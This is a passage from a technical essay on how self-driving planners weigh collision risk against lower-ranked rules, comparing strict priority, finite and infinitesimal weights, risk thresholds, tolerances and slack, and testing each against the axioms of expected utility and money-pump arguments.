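When outcomes are known, δ is 1 for a yes/no rule, and a weight just above D is enough. If collision probabilities can differ by as little as one in a million, the weight has to be a million times as large. If they can differ by any amount, however small, no finite weight reproduces the strict ranking, because a planner with weight w will accept an extra collision risk smaller than G/w in exchange for a gain of G on the lower rules. The strict ranking never allows this trade, however small the risk, so it violates the continuity axiom.

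A planner that estimates risk by simulating n equally likely futures does have a smallest difference in estimated risk, 1/n, so it needs a collision weight above nD to keep the priority strict. If a new computer lets it simulate 10,000 futures instead of 100, the minimum weight becomes 100 times larger, even though the value of avoiding a collision has not changed.

The pedestrian example from Wongpiromsarn gives some actual numbers. Braking to a stop scores 15 on traffic flow and 12.25 on comfort, and holding speed has an expected collision score of 225p, where p is the chance that someone steps out without looking. If flow and comfort each have a weight of 1, braking wins only if

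225p × w > 27.25.

At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the collision weight must exceed about 121. At 1 in a million, it must exceed about 121,000.

Lane keeping needs its own weight. Moving over by a metre scores 1 on that rule and 0 on the others, so braking ranks above it only if the lane weight is more than 27.25. A lane weight of 28 and a collision weight of 125 put all four manoeuvres in the order the strict ranking gives when p is 1 in 1,000, but not when p is 1 in a million.

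| Manoeuvre | Strict rank | Weighted score, p = 1 in 1,000 | Weighted score, p = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake to a stop | 1 | 27.25 | 27.25 |
| Move over by 1 m | 2 | 28.00 | 28.00 |
| Hold speed | 3 | 28.13 | 0.03 |
| Slow gently | 4 | 220.52 | 198.67 |

The strict ranking is the same in both cases, but the weighted score moves the option of holding speed from third place to first. Most people would probably consider that the better answer when the chance of a collision is one in a million. A weight can therefore be too small to reproduce the strict ranking and still produce good driving.

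### When the numbers run out of digits

A designer who still wants to imitate the strict ranking might choose enormous weights. With six rules and a ratio of a million between each rule and the next, the weights run from 10³⁰ down to 1, which is far too wide a range for the 16 or so digits of double-precision arithmetic.

Suppose a trajectory has a one-in-a-million risk of a collision. The collision rule then adds 10²⁴ to its score. Double-precision numbers near 10²⁴ are about 134 million apart, so adding a full unit of violation of the fifth rule (weight one million) or the sixth (weight 1) leaves the stored total unchanged. Two trajectories that differ only on those rules get identical scores, and the planner chooses between them arbitrarily, even though the designer ranked the rules to prevent this.

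A planner with a short list of candidates can avoid this by storing the expected violations separately and comparing them rule by rule. An optimiser that searches for a trajectory usually works by improving a single number. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* instead handles the risks directly in rank order, using bounds so that it doesn't have to solve each level exactly before starting the next.

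### The weight as a price

A designer who chooses a finite weight gives up strict priority and must decide how to trade collision risk against everything else. In the pedestrian example, a collision weight of 121 makes hitting someone at 15 m/s as bad as 1,000 needless emergency stops. A weight of 121,000 makes it as bad as a million. A regulator or a passenger could argue about a weight expressed in needless stops, but hardly about the bare number 121.

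The rate also applies to decisions the designer may not have considered. With a collision weight of 121 and a lane-keeping weight of 1, drifting a metre out of lane is as bad as a 1-in-27,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian at 15 m/s. If that seems wrong, at least one of the weights is wrong, even if the planner brakes when it should.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) turned this kind of check into a method in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to drive by trial and error and a reward function scores its attempts. For each reward function, they compared three outcomes: the car reaches its destination, crashes halfway, or stays parked. Under the continuity axiom, there is some probability of success at which setting out, and crashing otherwise, is exactly as good as staying parked. That probability shows how much risk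 the reward function tolerates.

For example, suppose success is worth 100, staying parked 0 and crashing −900. Setting out and staying parked are then equally good when 90% of trips succeed. On a 10 km route, that is one crash per 95 km, counting nine full trips and half of the tenth. A designer might easily approve a penalty of 900 without realizing that it implies a crash rate they would never accept.

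Knox and colleagues could make the calculation for nine published reward functions. Seven gave a higher score to crashing halfway through a trip than to staying parked. Even the most cautious of the nine allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game and the rest were for research systems, so the result is not evidence about cars on the road, but it shows how far off a weight can be when nobody works out what it implies. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until the learned driving looked satisfactory.

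One defence of low collision penalties is that if the penalty is large, a learner that still crashes often will stop moving. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start with a better driver, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The defence concerns training, so it does not justify low penalties in a planner that already drives well.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a hand-set collision penalty is also hard to interpret, because its effect depends on the size of the other rewards and penalties. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing them all in money, which removes the need for separate weights. Governments already price risk this way. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure meant for pricing small reductions in the risk of death.

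At that rate, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60, and avoiding a one-in-a-billion risk is worth just over a cent. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the car should wait up to about 35 minutes to avoid the first risk but only about two seconds to avoid the second. So it would not wait the ten seconds that strict priority requires to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk.

A finite weight on collision risk is open to challenge, partly because people dislike putting a price on a life. It also trades the passenger's time against the pedestrian's risk as if they were one person, which leaves out something important. A designer could respond by giving more weight to harm to people outside the car. Strict priority also involves choosing a weight, because it treats any collision risk as infinitely important relative to comfort or time. A designer who chooses an infinite weight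 should defend it like any other.

### Infinitesimal weights

There is a way to keep the infinite price and still write the score as a single sum. Let η be a positive infinitesimal. In the pedestrian example, the collision rule can have a weight of 1, lane keeping a weight of η, and flow and comfort a weight of η² each. Holding speed then has an expected score of 225p, moving over scores η, and braking scores 27.25η². For every real probability p above zero,

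27.25η² < η < 225p,

so braking comes first, moving over second and holding speed third, as under strict priority. If p is exactly zero, holding speed scores zero and comes first, which is also correct.

The planner calculates these expected values by ordinary algebra, so it still ranks lotteries by expected utility, only with a different kind of number. A penalty of 1/η obeys the usual rules of arithmetic, so a 1% risk of incurring it is ten times as bad as a 0.1% risk. An ordinary infinite penalty would make both risks equally bad.

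Continuity fails because holding speed and braking are equally good only when p = 0.121η², and no real-valued probability has that value. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) proves a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for the surreal numbers, which include the real numbers along with infinite and infinitesimal ones. Its modified continuity axiom allows the mixing probability to be surreal too, so p can take the value at which the two actions are equally good.

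Infinitesimal utilities closely resemble the lists in Hausner's theorem. A utility of 3 + 2η − η², where η is a positive infinitesimal, corresponds to the list (3, 2, −1), and we compare two such utilities by the first entry in which their lists differ. The two-number utility of Shakerinava and colleagues can be written as minus the probability of disaster plus η times the expected reward.

*Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* proves a much more general result about gambles whose payoffs are already in units of utility. Suppose that an agent can compare all such gambles and that its preferences are coherent, which roughly means that it never accepts a finite set of exchanges that add up to a loss. Its preferences then have an expected-utility representation in some number system that extends the reals. The proof doesn't assume continuity or take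 transitivity as a separate assumption. Whether a strict planner has a utility function therefore depends partly on whether utilities must be real numbers.

Infinitesimal weights reproduce the strict ranking exactly, so they don't change how the car drives. They make it possible to compute the strict optimum without guessing how large the weights must be.

### What researchers have computed with them

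In *A Non-Archimedean Interior Point Method for Solving Lexicographic Multi-Objective Quadratic Programming Problems*, Fiaschi and Cococcioni (2021) prove that a problem with strictly ranked objectives has the same solutions as a single weighted sum in which each weight is infinitesimal compared with the one before. Their software stores a number as a fixed-length list of coefficients, one for each power of the infinitesimal η. Because each objective's level has its own coefficient, a small score on the lowest objective isn't lost to rounding when the score on the top objective is large.

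The first test has two variables and two objectives. The more important objective is to maximise 8x₁ + 12x₂, which reaches its maximum of 840 at every point on the line from (0, 70) to (30, 50). Among those points, (30, 50) maximises the less important objective, 14x₁ + 10x₂. After five steps the algorithm had reached 840 at about (18.45, 57.70). The remaining error on the first objective was then negligible, so the infinitesimal part of the score determined the next steps. The algorithm moved to (29.88, 50.08) and then, to two decimal places, to (30, 50). It optimised both objectives without solving a separate problem for each.

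They solved three other small problems, two of them with curved (quadratic) objectives, and ranked at most three objectives in any problem. An earlier method for purely linear problems had handled more. *Linear lexicographic optimization and preferential bidding system* (2022) reports that the method's developers tested it on five examples, one with 200 objectives and the other four with at most seven. *Informed deep hierarchical classification* (2024) uses the same equivalence to train neural networks that sort items into categories and subcategories.

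These results are encouraging, but Fiaschi and Cococcioni's method is far from ready for a planner that must choose a trajectory several times a second. It handles only convex problems, and obstacles usually make planning non-convex because a car can pass them on the left or the right but can't drive through them. Storing only a few coefficients per number also limits precision. When Fiaschi and Cococcioni inverted a small matrix using three coefficients per number, the errors were of order η², uncomfortably close to the smallest quantities in the problem. Using five reduced the errors to order η⁴ but required more computation.

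In *Lexicographic Descent*, Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues give computing burden and numerical stability as reasons infinitesimal weights are little used. They instead use real weights that grow further apart during the search. In simulations based on recorded Waymo drives, they compared their method with solving for the rules in order, giving both the same number of steps. The two tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios, and their method had lower average violations of all five rules.

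They also built 15 variants of a scenario in which another car cuts in and brakes. In 13 of them, their method did better than solving in order, mostly by changing lanes where solving in order left the car stuck in traffic. But its average violation of the collision rule across all 15 was 0.0038, against 0.00006 for solving in order. If a planner had to choose a method before knowing which variant it would face, and each variant was equally likely, a strict ranking of expected violations would favour solving in order, even though it did worse in 13 of the variants.

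The weights themselves would be useless for weighing risks. Penlington and colleagues increased them so slowly that, after all 480 steps of a search, each rule had only about 2.2 times the weight of the one below it, and the collision rule had about 22 times the weight of the lane rule, the lowest-ranked. That was enough to guide the search to good trajectories when the other cars followed recorded paths. But a planner that used the same weights to average over uncertain futures would treat a one-in-22 chance of a full unit of collision violation as no worse than a full unit of lane violation that was sure to happen.

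## Accepting a small risk: thresholds, tolerances and the axioms they break

A strict ranking lets the smallest difference in collision risk override all lower rules, while a finite weight forces the designer to decide how much collision risk to trade for other goals. Many engineers avoid both by choosing a level of risk that they consider acceptable. Below that level, the planner treats all options as equal on the collision rule and lets the lower rules decide. This creates the ties that the lower rules need to have any effect, but the planner then violates an axiom that the strict ranking satisfied.

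### The excess over a threshold

Wongpiromsarn builds the acceptable level into each rule. Let r(τ) be the uncertain violation score of trajectory τ. The designer chooses a risk measure ρ, which turns the distribution of r(τ) into one number, and a threshold γ. The planner then scores the trajectory on that rule as

max(ρ(r(τ)) − γ, 0),

and compares these excesses in order of priority. Every trajectory with a risk at or below γ scores zero. A planner that compares expected violations and accepts no risk is the special case in which ρ is the expected value and γ is zero.

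Each rule can have its own measure. The table shows four common ones applied to the collision score for holding speed in the pedestrian example. That score is 225 with a probability of 0.1% and otherwise zero.

| Risk measure | Definition | Value for holding speed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Average score over all outcomes | 0.225 |
| Worst case | Highest possible score | 225 |
| Quantile at level α (value at risk, or VaR) | Lowest number d such that the score is d or less with probability at least α | 0 if α is at most 99.9%, otherwise 225 |
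| Tail average at level α (conditional value at risk, or CVaR) | Average score over the worst 1 − α of outcomes | 0.225/(1 − α) if α is at most 99.9%, otherwise 225 |

The exact definition of the tail average for a score f is the minimum, over all numbers β, of

β + E[max(f − β, 0)]/(1 − α).

At the 99% level, the worst 1% of outcomes for holding speed consists of the 0.1% in which the car hits someone and 0.9% in which nothing happens, so the tail average is 22.5.

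The quantile does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond its level are. At 99.9%, a 0.1% chance of hitting someone at 15 m/s and a 0.1% chance of touching someone at 1 m/s both score zero. With a threshold of zero, this measure limits the probability of a collision to 0.1%, which engineers call a chance constraint. The tail average distinguishes the two cases, which is a good reason to prefer it for collisions.

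### How the winner changes

The designer's choice of measure and threshold can make any of the four pedestrian manoeuvres the best. In the table, the thresholds for traffic flow and comfort are zero.

| Collision measure | Collision threshold | Lane threshold | Best manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0 | Below 1 m | Brake to a stop |
| Expected value | 0.225 or more | Below 1 m | Hold 15 m/s |
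| Quantile at 99.9% or lower | 0 | Below 1 m | Hold 15 m/s |
| Quantile above 99.9%, or worst case | 0 | Below 1 m | Brake to a stop |
| Quantile above 99.9%, or worst case | 0 | 1 m or more | Move over by 1 m |
| Quantile above 99.9%, or worst case | At least 175 but below 225 | Below 1 m | Slow gently |

The last row shows the danger of choosing a threshold because it looks reasonable as a number. Slowing gently wins there because its worst impact, at about 13.2 m/s, falls within the threshold, while an impact at 15 m/s does not. The designer has in effect accepted hitting a pedestrian at 48 km/h but not at 54 km/h. The measure also does not reflect that slowing makes a collision ten times as likely. Slowing can also win under the tail average if the level is above about 99.87% and the threshold is at least 175 but below the tail average for holding speed.

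A small change in the forecast can also change which plan the planner chooses. With the quantile at 99.9% and a threshold of zero, the car holds its speed if the chance of someone stepping out is 0.1%. If the estimate rises to 0.11%, the quantile jumps from 0 to 225 and the car brakes to a stop. The tail average rises smoothly with the probability, but the planner's choice still flips when that average passes the threshold.

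Wongpiromsarn concludes that no manoeuvre is best under every measure and every acceptable level of risk. That is correct, so a designer who adopts thresholds to avoid choosing weights has to justify the thresholds instead.

Thresholds can also be too generous. Wongpiromsarn proves that if some trajectory is within the threshold on every rule, the optimal trajectories are exactly those that are within every threshold. The planner ranks all of these equally, however much they differ in comfort. A designer can avoid this by giving the lowest-ranked rule a threshold of zero, which nearly always leaves something to improve.

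### Searching with thresholds

Four candidates are easy to compare, but a planner that searches a continuous range of trajectories has no formula for the risk and no gradient to follow, so it has to estimate each trajectory's risk by simulation. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, Wongpiromsarn's follow-up from September 2026, gives a search method for this case. It assumes that when the trajectory's parameters change by some distance, the risk changes by at most L times that distance, for a known L. If the trajectory at the centre of a region has risk q, and every trajectory in the region is within distance d of the centre, then all their risks lie between q − Ld and q + Ld.

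The search takes the rules in order of priority:

1. Estimate the risk at the centre of each region, and use it to bound the excess throughout the region.
2. Discard every region whose lower bound is worse than the best excess found so far.
3. Split the widest remaining region in two and repeat, until the computing budget for this rule runs out or every remaining region is certain to be within the threshold.
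4. Keep only trajectories that do at least as well on this rule as the best one found, and move on to the next rule.

The certified gap is the difference between the best excess found and the lowest possible excess. It limits how far the planner's choice can be from the best available on that rule, among the trajectories still under consideration. Wongpiromsarn proves that the gaps are valid whenever the search stops. Under further assumptions, they shrink to zero as the computing budget grows. The threshold also makes the search easier, because once the planner finds a trajectory within it, the planner can stop minimising that risk and only filter out trajectories that exceed the threshold.

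On a two-variable test problem with a known solution, the method certified as small a gap as its best rival and ruled out poor regions faster. The more realistic test was a simulated highway merge. A car travelling at 15 m/s has five seconds to move into the next lane, between one vehicle that starts 45 metres ahead and another 35 metres behind. Eight numbers describe the shape of its path. The planner tests each path against the same 200 simulated futures, in which the other drivers respond promptly, late, weakly or not at all. The driver behind fails to respond in about 10% of cases and the driver in front in about 30%.

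| Rule, from most to least important | Risk measure | Threshold | Excess at the start | Excess at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap with another vehicle | Average of the worst 5% | 0.015 m | 0 | 0 |
| No braking by the vehicle behind | Average of the worst 10% | 2.75 m/s² | 0.28 | 0 |
| Three-second gaps in front and behind | Average of the worst 10% | 2.0 s short | 0 | 0 |
| Comfortable acceleration and curvature | None, since it depends only on the car | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

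The starting path was a smooth merge that did not account for the other vehicles. The search found a path within the braking threshold after 0.66 milliseconds and reached its final choice within 22 of its allotted 50 milliseconds.

That is fast enough for a planner that updates 20 times a second, but it excludes the time spent simulating. The search made about 370 risk evaluations per run. Each evaluation of one of the top three rules uses all 200 futures, so a single decision could require up to 74,000 simulated merges. Wongpiromsarn notes that in practice a neural network usually replaces the simulator. The certified gaps do not account for the network's errors, or for the error from using only 200 futures. Wongpiromsarn also estimated L by sampling pairs of paths and increasing the largest slope found, so the gaps are valid only if that estimate was high enough. The merging test shows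 that the method can handle this kind of problem, but it included no rival planner, so it does not show that the method drives better than the alternatives.

The thresholds in this test deserve as much attention as the algorithm. At 15 m/s, the two other vehicles are about 5.3 seconds apart, so the merging car can't keep a three-second gap on both sides unless the other drivers make room. With a threshold of zero, the planner would focus on reducing the shortfall, and comfort would rarely affect its choices. The two-second threshold avoids this, but it allows an average gap of only about one second in the worst tenth of futures.

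The collision threshold is more troubling. Suppose a path avoids contact in 199 of 200 futures and overlaps another car by 15 centimetres in the other. The worst 5% is ten futures, so the tail average is 0.15/10 = 0.015 metres, and the path satisfies the collision rule despite a 1-in-200 chance of a crash. Few people would accept that rate for a routine merge if the designer had expressed it as a probability.

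### Continuity below and above the limit

A simple example shows how a threshold affects the axioms. The top-ranked rule treats a collision as a yes/no event and limits its probability to 1%. Comfort ranks second, and a collision does not affect the comfort score. Let A be uneventful driving, B hard braking and C a collision.

A mixture of A and C with at most a 1% chance of C has no excess, so it ties with B on the collision rule and ranks above B on comfort. If the chance of C is above 1%, the mixture has a positive excess and ranks below B. On these three options, the planner therefore satisfies the Archimedean form of continuity, but it violates the exact-tie form because no mixture is exactly as good as B.

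However, the Archimedean form fails for other sets of options once the risk reaches the limit. Suppose black ice leaves the car three options: gentle steering with a 2% risk of collision, harsh steering with the same risk, and carrying straight on with a 3% risk. Gentle steering is best and carrying on is worst. Mixing any chance of carrying on into gentle steering raises the risk above 2%, so the mixture ranks below harsh steering. Above the limit, the planner is a strict planner again, and both forms of continuity fail.

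The excess rule still improves on a plain constraint. It picks one of the two least risky options, whereas the constraint rejects all three without ranking them. But when every option is dangerous, the lower rules again have no effect on the choice.

Below the limit, the problem is the opposite, because the planner ignores differences in collision risk. It prefers a 0.99% risk to no risk if the riskier option is even slightly more comfortable. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must reach a target on the far side of an unsafe region. Under strict priority, or with a threshold of zero, the agent goes around the region. With a positive threshold, it cuts through part of the region to shorten its path.

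A designer can reduce the problem by also counting collision risk in a weighted score below the limit. Suppose that hard braking adds 5 penalty points for discomfort and a certain collision adds 1,000. Hard braking is then as good as uneventful driving with a 0.5% risk of collision, so continuity holds for A, B and C, and the 1% limit never affects that choice. The limit matters most when the score gives collisions too little weight. If a collision adds only 100 points, a 1% risk adds 1 point, and only the limit stops the planner from accepting a higher risk to avoid hard braking.

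### Why independence fails

Comparing options by their expected rule violations, in strict priority order, satisfies the independence axiom because mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, shrinks every difference between them by the same factor. A threshold violates independence because mixing can push one option over the limit and leave the other below it.

Suppose again that the limit is 1%. Option A is comfortable and has a 0.5% risk of collision, option B is uncomfortable and has no risk, and option C has a 1.8% risk.

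| Option | Collision risk | Excess over 1% |
|---|---|---|
| A (comfortable) | 0.5% | 0 |
| B (uncomfortable) | 0% | 0 |
| Half A, half C | 1.15% | 0.15 percentage points |
| Half B, half C | 0.9% | 0 |

The planner ranks A above B because both are within the limit and A is more comfortable. When each is mixed with C, only the mixture containing B is within the limit, so the planner ranks that mixture higher.

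In traffic, C could stand for an even chance that a lorry pulls out and leaves the car with a 1.8% risk whatever it had planned to do. The choice between A and B then matters only if the lorry stays where it is, and in that case the planner ranks A higher. A defender of the limit could reply that a regulator wants to cap total risk, so the car should take fewer avoidable risks when it also faces an unavoidable one. That policy is coherent, but it makes the car drive less comfortably in one situation because of what might have happened in another. It can also produce plans that the planner no longer prefers when the time comes to carry them out.

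Mixing can also reverse the order in the other direction. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) studies when maximising a single reward can express a goal. It considers an agent that maximises one reward while keeping the expected value of another above a fixed level. In its example, an option that meets the constraint ranks above one that does not. When each is mixed equally with a third option, both mixtures meet the constraint, and the one containing the option that failed it ranks higher because it has the higher reward. The paper shows that such goals can also violate continuity.

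The same effect can make a planner choose between two actions by tossing a coin. Suppose the limit applies to expected violations, light braking carries a 2% risk, and hard braking carries none. Light braking is over the limit, so the planner prefers hard braking. But tossing a coin between them has a 1% risk, which is within the limit, and half the expected discomfort of hard braking. The planner therefore ranks the coin toss above both of its components, which independence rules out. If a fleet followed this policy, half of the cars would take a risk that the designer had declared unacceptable.

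Shakerinava and colleagues trace two practical disadvantages of constraints to these failures. An agent with a constraint may have to randomise to do as well as possible, and its best fixed policy may depend on where it starts. They prove that a strictly ranked agent always has a best policy that involves no randomness and works from every starting point, provided that there are finitely many states and actions and the agent discounts future rewards. In these two respects, strict ranking is better behaved than constraints, the usual repair for it.

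Some risk measures violate independence even without a threshold. With a yes/no collision rule, the 99% tail average is 1 for any collision probability of 1% or more, because the worst 1% of outcomes are then all collisions. Risks of 1.5% and 2% therefore tie. If the planner mixes each equally with a safe option, the risks fall to 0.75% and 1% and the tail averages become 0.75 and 1, so the mixtures no longer tie.

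The effect of a threshold also depends on how the designer divides up the driving. Suppose the limit on collision risk is one in a million for each five-second plan. An hour contains 720 such plans, so a car that always used its full allowance would have a collision about every 1,400 hours. Nothing in the rule makes the planner use less than its allowance when doing so would reduce comfort. Applying the same limit to a whole hour would be about 720 times as strict. Huemer objected to thresholds in ethics because small risks add up in this way. A weighted score largely avoids the problem, because the penalties for small risks add up to about the same total however the designer divides the trip.

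### Tolerances between pairs of options

Another common idea is to treat two options as tied if their risks are close. This seems sensible when the risk estimates are noisy. If a planner simulates 100 futures and the true risk is 1%, the standard error of its estimate is about one percentage point, so it can't reliably tell 0.6% from 1.2%. A designer might therefore set a tolerance of one percentage point and have the planner choose the more comfortable of two options whose risks differ by no more than that.

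Suppose that hard, moderate and light braking have collision risks of 0%, 0.6% and 1.2%, and that lighter braking is more comfortable. The planner ranks moderate above hard braking because the difference in risk is within the tolerance and moderate braking is more comfortable. It ranks light above moderate braking for the same reason. But the risks of light and hard braking differ by 1.2 percentage points, which exceeds the tolerance, so the collision rule ranks hard braking above light. The ranking is a cycle, which violates transitivity. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied preferences of this kind in 1969 and called them lexicographic semiorders.

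A planner with such a cycle has no best option, so its choice depends on details that should not matter. Suppose it goes through its list of candidates and keeps the winner of each comparison. It ends with light braking if the order is hard, moderate, light, with hard braking if the order is moderate, light, hard, and with moderate braking if the order is light, hard, moderate. A programmer who changed the order in which the software generates candidates could change how the car brakes without changing any rule.

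A fixed limit of 1% avoids the cycle. Hard and moderate braking both have zero excess, and light braking has an excess of 0.2 percentage points, so the order is moderate, hard, light. The ranking is transitive because each option's excess depends only on that option.

Sorting risks into levels, as Halder and colleagues do with known violations, is transitive for the same reason. If each level is one percentage point wide, risks of 0% and 0.6% fall in one level and a risk of 1.2% falls in the next. Nearly identical risks on either side of a boundary still count as different, but that is much less harmful than a cycle.

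### Slack measured from the best option

A third design measures risk relative to the best achievable value. The planner takes the rules in order and, for each rule, keeps every trajectory whose violation is within a fixed distance of the minimum, instead of only those that achieve the minimum. This distance is called the slack. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib introduced this version in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015) for Markov decision processes, which model an agent that moves between states by taking actions with uncertain results. They considered strict order too rigid because it rules out accepting a minimal risk in return for a large reduction in cost.

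They tested their method on choosing routes for a car that can drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour. The planner ranked travel time first when the driver was attentive and avoiding manual driving first when the driver was tired. For an attentive driver, a slack of ten seconds in travel time let the planner choose a slightly slower route to reach roads where the car could drive itself. On a map of central Boston, the planner chose direct routes for an attentive driver and longer, self-driving routes for a tired one. Across maps of ten cities, the method took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as optimising a weighted sum on the same kind of processor. The slack applied to travel time, not collision risk, so the test gives little evidence about how slack would work for safety.

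Slack has an advantage over a fixed limit when every option is dangerous. If the lowest available risk is 5%, a planner with a 1% limit reverts to strict priority, while one with a slack of one percentage point can still use the lower rules to choose among options with up to 6% risk. Whether that is desirable depends on the rules, since few people would accept another percentage point of risk in an emergency for extra comfort.

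The disadvantage is that the planner's choice depends on which other options are on the list. The table compares the three designs using the same three braking options and a limit, tolerance or slack of one percentage point.

| Available braking options | Fixed limit | Tolerance between pairs | Slack from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Moderate, light | Moderate | Light | Light |
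| Hard, light | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Hard, moderate, light | Moderate | No best option | Moderate |

With all three options available, the lowest risk is 0%, so the planner with slack keeps hard and moderate braking as candidates and chooses moderate for comfort. If hard braking is no longer available, the lowest risk is 0.6%, so light braking comes within the slack and the planner chooses it. The planner therefore accepts twice the risk because it lost an option it would not have chosen.

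Given two options at a time, the planner with slack makes the same choices as the planner with a tolerance, so its choices form the same cycle. It can still choose when given all three options, but no single ranking explains its choices from every list. The axioms of expected utility theory are conditions on such a ranking, so they can't be checked until the designer fixes the list.

Slack is also harder to apply when a plan consists of many decisions. Wray and colleagues divide it among the individual decisions. If the total slack is δ and the planner multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor g, each decision may give up at most (1 − g)δ. The losses then add up to at most

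(1 − g)δ × (1 + g + g² + …) = δ.

With a slack of ten seconds and a discount factor of 0.99, the planner may give up only a tenth of a second at each decision. It would therefore reject an eight-second detour, even if it gave up no time at any other junction.

Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, report that this method can produce plans that are arbitrarily worse than the best one. They instead apply the slack to the expected cost of the whole plan and solve one constrained problem for each objective. They measure the slack from the best achievable value, so some plan always stays within it, whereas a fixed constraint can be too tight for any plan to meet.

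However, their version also favours randomising. In their example, the first route has a main cost of 0 and a secondary cost of 1, and the second route has the reverse. With a slack of 0.3 on the main cost, a planner that doesn't randomise has to take the first route. A planner that takes the second route 30% of the time lowers the expected secondary cost to 0.7 and raises the expected main cost to 0.3, exactly what the slack allows.

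For a driving planner that samples its candidates at random, dependence on the list is the more serious problem. If the sampler misses a very safe trajectory, the lowest risk on the list rises, and so does the risk the planner will accept for comfort. A designer could prevent this by calculating the risk of one standard manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop, in every situation and measuring the slack from that. The acceptable risk would still vary with the traffic but no longer depend on the sampler. Within each situation it would be a fixed threshold, so the ranking would be transitive but would still violate independence.

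## Testing whether the planner's choices can be exploited

Thresholds, tolerances and slack let comfort influence the planner's choices, but each violates an axiom that strict priority satisfies. A designer can test whether a violation does harm by looking for a money pump, a series of choices that leaves the planner with an outcome it ranks below one it gave up. Because the loss is defined by the planner's own ranking, the test does not depend on anyone else's idea of good driving.

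### The test

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) counts an agent as exploited only if it gives something up to get what it could have kept without any loss, even though it knew in advance every offer it would face. Advance knowledge matters because anyone can lose to a better-informed trader. The loss can be money or any other certain worsening of something the agent cares about, such as a minute's delay or a rougher ride.

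For a planner, the test has four steps:

1. Pick a few options that the planner ranks in the suspect way, and let it start with one of them.
2. Write down every offer and every chance event that will follow.
3. Work backwards from the last offer. At each point, find what the planner would choose, given what it would choose later.
4. Compare the result with refusing every offer. The planner fails if it ends up with a worse version of what it could have kept, however the chance events turn out.

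The test is also worth running without foresight, so that the planner treats each offer as the last. A planner that replans several times a second usually works this way, scoring each list of candidates without considering what the next list will contain. Changes in traffic add and remove candidates, just as a trader's offers change the options available. Gustafsson thinks we can learn little about rational agents from this version, because an agent with a little foresight can avoid being exploited, but that objection doesn't apply to a planner that lacks foresight.

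### Strict priority with every rule ranked

A planner that ranks every rule and compares expected violations passes the test. It accepts a trade only if the new option is at least as good as the old one. Its ranking is transitive, so the last option in any chain of trades is at least as good as the first. The chain therefore can't end with the first option minus a payment.

A trader might try to get around this by trading before a coin toss and trading back afterwards. Stuart Armstrong's *Money pumping* (2009), a post on LessWrong, calls this a weak money pump because the agent ends up where it would have been without trading. Independence prevents this. Suppose the planner swaps an even chance of A or B for an even chance of C or D because it ranks the new lottery higher. Then either C is better than A or D is better than B, since otherwise averaging the expected violations could not make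 the new lottery better. So after at least one result of the toss, the planner holds something better than it would have had and will refuse to trade back. Armstrong at first assumed continuity, then added a note that the argument doesn't need it.

Looking ahead doesn't make the planner exploitable either. With these three axioms, working backwards finds the best available plan. Refusing every offer is one of the available plans, so the planner never chooses a plan it considers worse than that.

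The planner will still accept some terrible trades. Suppose that a 30-minute trip has a one-in-a-million risk of collision, and a trader offers to cut the risk by one in a billion for every ten minutes of delay. The planner accepts 1,000 times and arrives almost a week late. It would have accepted even if each cut had added ten years. These trades serve the passenger very badly, but they aren't self-defeating, because the planner ranks each new position above the one before. If the trader then offers to shorten the delay by ten minutes for an added one-in-a-billion risk, the planner refuses, so the trader can't run the sequence again.

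This proof applies to the ranking itself, but a real planner has to work from estimates of risk. If it simulates fresh random futures in every cycle, two nearly identical paths can swap ranks between cycles. Each resulting change of course makes the ride less comfortable, and the car may end up on the path it started with. Strict priority makes this worse, because the smallest apparent difference in risk justifies any change of course. A designer can reduce the problem by testing all candidate paths against the same simulated futures and reusing those futures in the next cycle as far as new sensor data allow.

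### Gustafsson's argument for continuity

Gustafsson defends all four axioms of expected utility theory and finds continuity the hardest to defend. His example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death to get the second bar. The strict planner has the same pattern of preferences over uneventful driving, hard braking and a collision.

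Suppose the planner faces an otherwise uneventful drive with a one-in-a-billion risk of collision. A trader offers to remove the risk in exchange for a small, fixed amount of discomfort, and the planner accepts. It would accept the same discomfort to remove a risk of one in a trillion, or any smaller risk. As the risk shrinks, the trader gives up almost nothing, but the planner still accepts the full discomfort. Gustafsson calls this the Lexi-Pessimist Pump. He has a matching pump for agents that would accept a fixed loss for any chance of a prize, however small.

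Gustafsson's argument relies on completeness, transitivity and independence, which he has already defended. It also assumes that if one option is better than another, it stays better after some small worsening. The strict planner satisfies all four conditions, including the last, since it still ranks a very slightly uncomfortable drive above hard braking. Gustafsson also assumes that preferences are irrational if they force an agent into irrational choices in even one possible situation.

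The remaining premise, which he calls the Principle of Limit Unexploitability, is roughly that a rational agent won't pay a fixed amount for a trade that is arbitrarily likely to make no difference apart from the payment. He needs this premise because the strict planner never suffers a sure loss. In his pumps for the other axioms, the agent pays for something it could have kept, and the trader risks nothing. Here the trader has to take on a small risk, and the planner gets a real reduction in risk for its payment. He therefore describes the argument as only almost a money-pump argument.

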